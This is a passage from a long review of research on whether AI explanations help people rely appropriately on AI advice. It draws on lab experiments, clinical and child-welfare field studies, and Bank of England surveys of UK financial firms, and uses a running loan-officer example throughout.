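Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to think aloud as they judged the meals. Most of them preferred the similar meals, as did the people in the prediction experiment. The researchers suspect that talking made the participants think harder. If so, interviews in which doctors or loan officers talk through an explanation may overstate how well they would use it at work.

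Other studies show similar gaps between what people say and what they do. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when shown misleading explanations as when shown truthful ones that revealed the bias.

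### Two rates of reliance

Accuracy can rise even while people become worse at rejecting bad advice. To separate the two effects, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates. The first, relative AI reliance, measures how often people switch when they should:

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{cases where the person switches to right advice}}{\text{cases where the person starts wrong and the advice is right}}$$

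The second, relative self-reliance, measures how often people hold firm when they should:

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{cases where the person keeps a right answer}}{\text{cases where the person starts right and the advice is wrong}}$$

Both rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the AI.

Suppose the lender's officers initially disagree with the model about 140 applications. The model is right about 100 of them, and the officers are right about the other 40.

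| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Officer switches to right advice (out of 100) | 60 | 75 |
| Officer holds firm against wrong advice (out of 40) | 28 | 20 |
| Correct final decisions (out of 140) | 88 | 95 |
| Wrong advice followed | 12 | 20 |

With explanations, relative AI reliance rises from 60% to 75%, while relative self-reliance falls from 70% to 50%. The officers make seven more correct decisions, which would look like a clear success if only accuracy were reported, but they also follow wrong advice 20 times instead of 12.

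Whether explanations help the lender depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on how good the model is. If following wrong advice did twice as much harm as rejecting right advice, the lender would be slightly worse off with explanations. With a worse model, the officer might start out wrong and get right advice in only 40 cases, and start out right and get wrong advice in 100. The same change in the two rates would then reduce correct decisions from 94 to 80.

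Schemmer and colleagues tested explanations on 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI's advice was wrong for half of them. One group also saw the words that had influenced the AI most, according to the explanation method LIME. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without explanations and 38.9% with them, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without explanations and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Stated trust was almost identical in the two groups.

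This is one of the better results for explanations, because people accepted more right advice without clearly accepting more wrong advice. But they still rejected most of the right advice, and neither group's final accuracy was significantly better than what people achieved alone.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance (2024)* found a pattern closer to the loan officer example. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based only on features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Each effect could plausibly be as small as about 1 percentage point or less, or larger than 20, so the study is better evidence of their direction than of their size.

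Unless an experiment records what people decide without advice, mistakes they would have made anyway can look like overreliance on the AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without AI. When the AI was wrong, 93 of their final diagnoses matched its error. In 81 of these cases the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so only 12 diagnoses changed from correct to wrong. Still, the pathologists' final diagnoses were correct in only 26 of the cases where the AI was wrong, so they kept at most 26 of the about 38 diagnoses they had got right without it.

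### How good the advice is

Experiments on explanations conflict partly because the quality of the AI's advice differs from study to study. If the AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about when it fails. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations improved accuracy, but it tested only correct advice, so it could not have detected overreliance.

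*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), an influential earlier study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, used an AI that was about as accurate as its users. Participants classified reviews of beer or books as positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 people per task. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw explanations. This is a demanding test of explanations, because the confidence figure already gives people a reason to doubt some answers.

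On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. When the AI explained only its top answer, people did better if that answer was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they did worse if it was wrong.

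The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, explanations improved accuracy by 5% compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could easily spot those errors themselves. When they asked participants how they used the explanations, only 5% described checking the AI's reasoning, while 9% said they used the highlighted words to read faster.

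In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, covering 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. For example, if people are right 70% of the time and the model 85%, a combined score of 80% is better than the people's but worse than the model's. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Explanations did not significantly change how well the combinations performed.

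*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) found a limited benefit from explanations. In the experiment, 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether the asking prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable. The language model GPT-5.1 advised them, and the researchers chose advertisements so that its advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. Half of each group saw written explanations.

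Explanations raised the share of correct final decisions, which the researchers call appropriate reliance, by 2.1 percentage points (from 61.8% to 63.9%) among people who saw only the overall verdict, and by 3.8 points (from 63.1% to 66.9%) among those who also saw the separate verdicts. Participants decided only once, so the experiment did not measure how many changed their minds.

The improvement came from people following the AI more often. They followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice. Someone who always agreed with the AI would have scored 75%, eight points more than the best group.

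The separate verdicts mainly persuaded people to follow the AI. People followed it more when the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed, even though the researchers had made sure that the AI was no more accurate in those cases. People were not more careful when the verdicts disagreed. Across all conditions, showing the separate verdicts made people follow right advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) but overrule wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). At those rates, showing the verdicts would make people's decisions less accurate if the AI was right less than about 55% of the time.

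Mishra and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations did not improve it further. The small gain they found is compatible with that result, because most experiments are too small to detect an improvement of two or three points. Three points would matter to a lender making a million decisions, but the lender might gain more by improving the model or finding out which advice its officers wrongly reject.

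### How easy the explanation is to check

Examining an explanation takes effort, so people do not examine every one. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem alone.

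They tested this in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. The AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path through the maze, and if the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the first study, with 340 people, highlighted paths made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes but reduced it in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. In a maze that size, tracing a highlighted path is much faster than finding one.

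The form of the explanation also affected how often people followed wrong advice. When the AI gave its path in words, such as "left, up, right", they followed wrong advice more often than with highlighting, and about as often as with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed any wrong advice.

These results show that explanations can help people catch errors, but errors are unusually easy to catch in a maze, where anyone can see that a path through a wall is certainly wrong. The lender's explanation, "high debt and a short time in the job", offers no such check, because the officer cannot confirm the true risk. The closest equivalent would be a factual mistake, such as an employment date that contradicts the applicant's payslips. The officer will notice that only if the explanation shows the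 date and the officer can see the payslips.

### Explanations from language models

Language models usually answer a question and justify the answer in the same reply. Even if the justification is unfaithful, people can check whether it is a sound argument.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions with answers from an invented language model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether Theta explained its answers and whether it linked to sources.

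| | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as a useful explanation should. When half the answers were right, people were correct about 45% of the time with the answer alone, 48% with an explanation and 53% with sources. The scores are low because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong.

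Most participants never opened a source, so some of the benefit may have come from the presence or absence of links alone. People who did open sources were more accurate, but they may also have been more careful to begin with. Explanations also affected whether people expected to ask a follow-up question, which could matter in practice. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65% of people said they probably would ask one after a bare answer, but only 28% said so after an explained one.

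Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Like the wall in the maze, the contradiction gave people visible evidence against the answer, but most still accepted it. The comparison rests on only three contradictory explanations, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

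*Show me the evidence (2026)* tested explanations when people could easily read the underlying evidence. The 208 participants checked eight claims, with an AI verdict and two short documents that opened on the same screen. They could accept the verdict or say they would do more research. They accepted correct verdicts 73% of the time and wrong ones 36% of the time, and explanations made no significant difference to either rate. Participants still rated the explanations as more helpful than the AI's verdict and confidence alone.

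Participants also read less when they saw explanations. Without one, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw explanations. Reading less did no measurable harm here, perhaps because most people still read something. It could do more harm if the explanation left out an important fact from a document nobody opened. For a loan officer, the equivalent would be reading the model's summary of an application instead of the application.

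### What clinicians do with explained advice

Professionals might use explanations better than members of the public, because they know what a sensible reason looks like. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested AI explanations on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Each assessed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The explanations highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that had supposedly influenced the AI's prediction.

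Compared with working without AI, clinicians were more accurate with a normal AI model, by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The researchers also showed them deliberately biased models, including one that treated being 80 or older as a sign of pneumonia. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, so the explanations did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model, even though the clinicians had the training to question it.

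Heat maps may be part of the problem, because clinicians still have to guess why the highlighted area mattered. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

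Some explanation formats may work better than others. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate when explanations pointed to features of the image they were reading than when explanations were based on typical examples. The format also affected how much the radiologists relied on the AI, largely without their noticing.

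The effect of explanations also depends on expertise. The same paper cites research in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts did not benefit significantly. People who know less have more to gain from correct advice but are less able to recognise wrong advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding (2026)* describes experiments in which Xu and colleagues compared lay people with primary care physicians on skin diagnosis. Given explanations, some of them written by language models, lay people were more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better.

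Experience only partly protects people from over-relying on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, more experienced and self-assured professionals depended less on the AI. AI improved performance overall, but participants dropped correct first judgements after wrong advice at a rate of 7%. Organisations cannot rely on training to solve the problem either. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Qazi and colleagues in which doctors who had been taught about AI still showed automation bias (uncritical acceptance of a system's output) when they made diagnoses with a language model.

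Recent trials have mostly compared doctors who had a language model with doctors who did not, so they cannot isolate the effect of explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several of them. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than those without it, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. More direct evidence comes from Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

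### Making people think before they agree

If people accept advice because checking it takes effort, a designer can make accepting it slightly harder. This is usually called cognitive forcing. The system may hide its advice until the user asks for it, make the user wait, or require a provisional decision first. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made the best decisions when they had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the measures that improved reliance, but report no effect for common explanations based on examples or features.

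Cognitive forcing designs make people work harder and are less pleasant to use. A 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Cognitive forcing also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than those who do not. A lender that judged such a design by its officers' satisfaction would probably remove it.

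Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answers. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a 2026 study in which Cabitza and colleagues examined systems that give a second opinion after the user has decided. In that study, ignoring correct advice was a more common and more serious problem than following wrong advice. The low switching rate in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel experiment fits this pattern.

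A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, compared doctors who saw the AI's opinion first with doctors who used it as a second opinion. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but neither clearly outperformed the AI alone. This suggests that the order matters less than Green and Chen's result implies, at least when the AI is strong enough that doctors lose little by agreeing with it.

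*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes that the system give a supporting explanation only when the user's trust is low. This would give doubtful users a reason to reconsider without giving users who already trust the system another reason to agree. However, the system has to estimate trust during the task, and low trust is sometimes justified. If an officer doubts the figure of 0.40 because of what they know about the nurse, the system should not try to change their mind.

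A sensible version for the lender would have officers record a provisional decision and a short reason before they see the model's figure, at least for applications near the threshold. If an officer then changes the decision, the record shows what changed it. The lender could also use these records to calculate both reliance rates for cases where it later learns which decisions were right.

### What the laboratory leaves out

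In the usual experimental design, participants must decide before they see the advice, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing. Many real systems show the score as soon as the user opens the case. Laboratory studies may therefore underestimate how often people at work follow wrong advice and overestimate how often they reject right advice.

Participants also have little at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correctly solved maze, and people followed wrong advice less often when the bonus was larger. Doctors and loan officers have much stronger reasons to care about the outcome, so they might check more carefully. But they can also be blamed for their decisions. If managers question every decision that departs from the model's advice and none that follows it, agreeing is the safe choice, whatever the explanation shows. None of the participants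 in the online experiments had to defend a decision to a patient, an applicant or an appeal panel.

Many of these experiments give people more time than they would have in a busy office. *Show me the evidence* gave people up to five minutes for each claim. Mishra and colleagues made participants look at each advertisement for at least 20 seconds before moving on, so no one could respond within a few seconds, as an official approving recommendations might. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make wrong advice overturn correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the consequences worse.

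Most of these studies also last less than an hour. Over several months, users may learn where a model tends to fail, or they may stop reading its explanations after seeing hundreds that look the same. Bansal and colleagues told participants after each answer whether they had been right, so that they could learn quickly when to trust the AI. Loan officers may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, and they find out only for the loans they approve.

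In most of these experiments, participants know nothing relevant about the case that the AI could not also have used. This removes one of the best reasons to involve a person, who may have information the model lacks, like the nurse's reason for changing jobs. Jabbour and colleagues came closer, because their clinicians read about the patient's symptoms and history while the AI assessed only the X-ray. To test this properly, researchers would have to give some participants a fact that the model lacks and that changes the right answer, then measure how often an explanation leads them to use it.

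## Studies of decision support in use

In field studies, professionals often receive AI advice with no explanation. They compare the advice with other evidence, ask colleagues about it, ignore it, or learn where the tool tends to fail. Explanation software, meanwhile, has mostly helped the engineers who build the models.

### Who gets the explanations

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) describes a gap between explainability in practice and transparency for outsiders. The non-profit Partnership on AI based this account on interviews with about fifty people from around thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the other thirty or so described how their organisations had used them.

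The paper lists eight examples of explanation methods in use. Five served engineers, and the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None served borrowers, patients or other affected people.

Engineers used explanations to find faults. One company trained a model to detect when drivers raised their cheeks, and then found that it was relying on their mouths, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile.

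Another company used Shapley values to explain credit models for lenders. Before launch, risk analysts used them to check that a model relied on the same facts a person would. Customer support staff could tell borrowers what percentage of the decision came from each fact. For the refused applicant in the running example, that would be 58% from debt and 42% from job tenure. The company hoped to eventually show borrowers the explanations as reasons for decisions, but had not yet done so.

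Organisations had practical reasons for keeping explanations in-house. Explanations often conflicted with what experts in the field believed, took too long to compute, or risked revealing private data. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. The calculation was slow, and it kept picking out the same few unusual customers, who influenced everyone's premium.

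Most of the organisations that had used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, so they were probably more interested in the subject than other organisations. The interviews also took place before the European court rulings on credit scores.

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent interviews with 15 specialists in explaining models that process text, most of whom worked in industry. They usually wanted to justify a model's outputs, for example to win users' trust or comply with regulations. Eleven said their methods were not good enough for their purposes. They struggled to judge the quality of an explanation, and one that made sense to them could be unclear to a client. The researchers had contacted 94 people, so the 15 who took part may not be typical.

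*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a study of 22 practitioners, found that practitioners often work on interpretability to build trust between people in an organisation as well as trust in the model. A data scientist at the lender might use the table of risks to persuade the legal department to approve the model. This use is legitimate, but it does not benefit the applicant.

An official commitment to explainability is weak evidence that anyone receives explanations. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) cites 22 interviews at the BBC, where policies and AI principles formally included transparency and explainability, but teams interpreted and applied them differently.

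### Factory warnings

Unexplained warnings cause less trouble when staff can inspect the equipment themselves. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes two companies that used software to predict equipment faults. At a German car maker, he interviewed a plant operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner while the company was introducing the software. Early tests produced many false warnings. Each warning required an on-site inspection, so operators collected them and decided which were urgent. When a warning proved false, or a machine broke down without one, operators and technical experts considered whether to change the thresholds.

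The other company makes pumps and monitors them for its customers. Electricians and mechatronic engineers work with data analysts to interpret unusual readings, and the analysts pass on what they learn to the developers.

A lender could copy the habit of treating errors as a reason to change the model, although a loan officer cannot inspect an applicant's future the way an operator inspects a machine. Herrmann also argues that managers must give staff time to consider explanations and must support those who challenge the AI. His evidence comes from a few interviews and group discussions, and he presents his patterns as options, not proven best practice.

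### Sepsis Watch

At Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, a deep learning model called Sepsis Watch estimates every hour how likely each adult patient in the emergency department is to develop sepsis. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, describe how the hospital introduced it. They draw on 27 interviews, more than 30 hours of observation and their team's experience over two and a half years.

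The team chose not to explain the scores. Hospitals treat sepsis in a standard way whatever its cause, and experts often disagree about which patients have it. The team was more worried about alarm fatigue. An earlier warning system had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications.

With Sepsis Watch, a specialist nurse monitors the model's risk scores on a tablet and calls the emergency physician about each high-risk patient. The physician, who does not see the screen, decides whether to treat. Only about one in five patients flagged as high risk had or developed sepsis, so a physician who treated everyone flagged would treat about four patients unnecessarily for each one who needed treatment.

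To deal with this, the nurses began, on their own initiative, to read the patient's full record before calling so that they could answer the physician's questions. Sendak and colleagues think staff may have trusted the model too much at first, but adjusted as they gained experience.

The nurse read the record and gave the physician clinical reasons to assess, rather than only a score. These reasons described the patient and may have been unrelated to how the model produced its score. That is acceptable for deciding on treatment, and perhaps even an advantage, because the nurse can consider information the model did not. But the nurse's reasons would not help anyone find out why the model kept flagging the wrong patients.

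The team relied on other measures to earn trust. It tested the model on the hospital's own records, then ran it for three months before launch with access limited to a few clinical experts. Nurses had one-to-one training during the first two weeks of use, and a committee met monthly to review problems. Staff also had a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, similar to a drug label, with the model's accuracy, a note that it could not give reasons for its scores, and a warning not to use it in intensive care without further evaluation.

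Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions need to be explainable but a model's outputs do not. Their study is good evidence that staff can make an unexplained model part of routine care, but weaker evidence that explanations are unnecessary, because it had no comparison group of staff who received them. The tool's developers also wrote the study, although an independently funded anthropologist carried out the interviews and observations. Results from the trial of the tool's effect on patients were not yet available.

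### Three radiology departments

Staff do not always put this much work into unexplained advice. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital. Over ten months, they observed the radiologists for more than 500 hours, recorded over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews.

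Each department had an AI tool that gave results without reasons. Published studies had reported good accuracy for all three tools. The radiologists made their own judgement before looking at the tool's result, and the two differed in most of the cases the researchers observed.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Detailed CT scans | Mammograms | One hand X-ray |
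| Uncertainty before seeing the AI's result | High | High | Lower |
| Usual response to disagreement | Examine the area again | Glance at it and move on | Puzzle over it, but not investigate |
| Consistent use of AI results | Yes | No | No |

The lung radiologists zoomed in on each area the tool had marked, changed the contrast and compared it with older scans. They often changed their diagnosis as a result. One radiologist rejected one of the tool's three suggestions and accepted the other two. The radiologists felt more confident in their conclusions even when they overruled the tool.

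The breast radiologists typically assessed more than 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes on each. They complained that the tool marked harmless spots that looked just like others it had left unmarked. Many thought the tool was not worth their time. In the bone-age department, radiologists tried to guess which bones the tool was using, but had no way of finding out.

All three tools were opaque, so opacity alone cannot explain why only one department made good use of its tool. The lung radiologists could check a suggestion against detailed images, and they believed the tool sometimes found things they had missed. This fits the maze experiments, in which people caught more errors when the AI's answer was easy to check. Radiologists in all three departments decided before seeing the tool's advice, which suggests that deciding first is not enough to make people take the advice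 seriously.

The researchers could not tell which department's approach was best for patients, because they lacked data on long-term health outcomes. If most of the extra areas the breast tool marked really were harmless, ignoring them was sensible. But in one case, a radiologist called a patient back because of an area the tool had not marked, which a colleague later judged benign. Paying more attention to the tool might have spared the patient the extra imaging.

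An explanation might have helped the breast radiologists dismiss false alarms faster, but only if it showed why one spot mattered and an identical-looking one did not, within the few seconds they could spare. A coloured patch over the spot would have added little to the tool's existing mark.

### What clinicians say they want

Seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units discussed a prototype that predicts when a patient will deteriorate (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026, *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*). They saw two cases in which explanation methods gave different reasons or ranked the reasons differently.

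These conflicts did not worry the participants much as long as the alert was right. Six participants indicated they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One nurse said they would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, and would then find out what was wrong with the patient.

But every alert in the exercise was correct, so the study could not show whether conflicting explanations would help clinicians recognise a false alert or distract them from it. In practice, clinicians would not know in advance which alerts were right. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most while users are getting to know a tool. This is plausible and matches what happened with Sepsis Watch, but none of the participants had used the prototype at work, so they were predicting how their trust would develop.

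Staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina had similar views. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026), 16 doctors, nurses, pharmacists, social workers and other staff tried a mock-up that rated three hypothetical patients' risk of "viral failure", meaning that treatment no longer controls the virus. They thought aloud as they used it, then answered a survey and gave interviews.

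One participant would open an explanation only if the model's rating differed from their own. Others wanted to see the reasons so they could act on them. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from having no transport, they would deal with that first. Another imagined a breakdown that attributed 15 percentage points of the risk to homelessness, which would be a reason to ask a social worker about housing.

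Clinicians can reasonably want this, but the mock-up's explanations came from LIME, which describes only the model, not what would happen if the patient found housing. To find out what helps, the clinic would need evidence about what happened to similar patients who received housing or transport.

The participants also noticed simpler problems. The charts numbered patients' visits instead of dating them, which made changes over time hard to interpret. One participant wanted to know when the clinic had recorded a patient's drug use, since the information might be years old. A date next to each fact would be easy to add and could prevent more mistakes than a better explanation algorithm.

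Wu and colleagues tested a prototype, so their results do not show how often staff would open an explanation during a busy clinic. Someone who has agreed to spend an hour discussing a prototype has much more time to look at its explanations.

### Child-welfare screening

Records of real decisions are less vulnerable to this problem. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the child's long-term risk, without showing which facts produced it.

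In a 2020 study of the county's records, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova examined how staff responded when a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. The staff had no explanation of the score, but they had the caller's account and access to the family's records. They did not catch every error, but the study shows that people with good independent evidence can recognise some bad advice without knowing how the model produced it.

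Anna Kawakami and colleagues later observed and interviewed staff at the agency for a study published in 2022. Call screeners relied on details that the tool did not consider and on their own ideas about its weaknesses. Some tried to guess the score before looking at it, to learn how the tool behaved. Screeners also pointed out that the tool predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years, while they were mainly concerned with whether the child was safe now. Explaining the score would not resolve that difference or relieve the pressure some staff felt to avoid disagreeing with the tool too often.

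Auste Simkute and Ewa Luger of the University of Edinburgh, with colleagues, argue in *Explainability for Experts* (2021) that explanations should fit how professionals already make decisions, which varies with their experience, the risk involved and the time available. They base this on a review of psychological research rather than fieldwork. Under their proposal, it would be better to show a hotline worker what the tool had left out, such as the caller's account, than to rank inputs the worker already knows about.

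### What training, local testing and a contact can do

Testing a model on local cases can show users where it is weak, which is some of what people expect from explanations. If the lender listed its test results by type of borrower, loan officers would see how few cases the figure of 0.40 is based on. Training could then teach them to be cautious with estimates based on so few cases.

Neither measure would tell the officer that the nurse's short time in the job had counted against the application. The officer could call a named contact on the model team, who could rerun the application with a longer time in the job and report the result. The contact would then be useful because they could provide a counterfactual explanation. At Duke, the nurse who phoned the physician could not provide one for the sepsis model, but could describe the patient's condition, which mattered more for the treatment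 decision.

These measures take a lot of time and staff. The Duke team worked on its project for two and a half years, and the hospital created a full-time post for someone to work with front-line staff. A hospital that bought the model might receive little more than the one-page sheet, with its instruction that new users first test the model on their own patients. If the hospital skipped that test, its staff would have neither explanations nor good evidence that the model worked there.

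They also do little for affected people. Someone refused a loan does not attend the lender's training and cannot call the model team. Sendak and colleagues expected Duke's patients to rely on their doctors and on the hospital's ethical review, and thought tools that deal more directly with patients would need additional ways to earn trust.

### Linking explanations to outcomes

None of these clinical studies compared patients whose clinicians saw explanations with patients whose clinicians did not. A comparison based on deaths would have to be very large. At Duke's hospital, about 10% of patients who develop sepsis die during their stay. If explanations reduced this to 9%, a trial would need about 13,500 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

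The hospital admits just over 40,000 patients a year, and about a fifth of them develop sepsis. A trial that included all the sepsis patients would take more than three years. A trial in the emergency department, where just over 40% of the cases begin, would take about eight years, and by then the hospital would probably have replaced the model.

Researchers could get a useful answer sooner by randomly varying whether staff see an explanation, then recording how quickly patients with sepsis receive treatment and how many patients without sepsis receive it unnecessarily. They should also record whether staff opened the explanation, because an unread explanation cannot have affected the decision.

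## Surveys and audits of organisations

The field studies covered a few hospitals and companies. Regulators and consultants estimate the explainability gap across a whole industry by surveying organisations about their systems, and researchers do so by auditing what companies and scientists publish. Most of the surveys record managers' opinions of their own systems, and none of the surveys discussed here counts how many affected people received an explanation they could use.

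### How well UK financial firms say they understand their AI

In October 2026, the Bank of England published the fourth edition of *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a survey it runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire.

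Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% claimed it for third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on contracts and vendor assurances. The 24% and 81% add up to more than 100%, so some firms seem to have given both answers.

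For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), each firm gave a single rating of how well it understood all its AI, whether it had built the systems or bought them. Among firms that used AI or planned to use it, 46% said they understood it only partially and 34% said they understood it completely. The report attributes the partial understanding largely to third-party models.

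| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms responding | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Firms' understanding of their AI | Complete 34%, partial 46% | Deep knowledge: own systems 77%, third-party systems 24% |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of systems rated highly important | 35% | 53% |

These answers do not show that understanding has improved. A firm with nine in-house models it knew well and one opaque vendor model could have answered "partial" in 2024 and claimed deep knowledge of its own systems in 2026, without learning anything in between. The regulators caution that the editions differ in scope and respondents. Still, the new question is more useful than the old one because the answers show where firms think the gap is.

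"Deep knowledge" is also an easy standard to meet. The lender's risk manager might know the table of risks by heart and truthfully claim deep knowledge of the model without having noticed that the figure of 0.40 comes from thirty borrowers. The manager's survey answer would be the same whether the lender sent refused applicants a good letter or no reasons at all.

### Explanation methods in use

In 2024, 81% of the firms already using AI had some method for explaining it. Feature importance, which ranks a model's inputs by their general influence, was the most common at 72%, followed by Shapley values at 64%. More than half of the firms used at least three methods.

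The 2024 figures suggest that using an explanation method is not enough to make a firm confident that it understands its AI. About 72 firms used at least one method, but only about 34 claimed complete understanding, so at least 38 used a method without making that claim. Some of them probably used these methods on their own models but could not use them on models they bought.

In these figures, a firm that calculated Shapley values once, while developing a single model, counts the same as one that explains every refusal. The figures also do not show who saw the explanations, though the Partnership on AI's interviews suggest it was mostly engineers.

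The technology has changed since then too. In 2024, 32% of reported systems used gradient boosting, the most common type of model, which adds up many small decision trees and works well with Shapley values. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, made up 17%. By 2026 generative AI accounted for 56% of systems, according to DIGIT. Dividing a written assessment among the thousands of words a language model has read is much harder than dividing a credit score among fifty inputs, so the 2024 figures are probably a poor guide to how much firms can explain today.

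### Depending on vendors for explanations

The growth in bought systems matters because the vendor usually holds the information needed to explain them. The increase is largest among systems that firms rate as highly important, and third parties now supply more than half of these.
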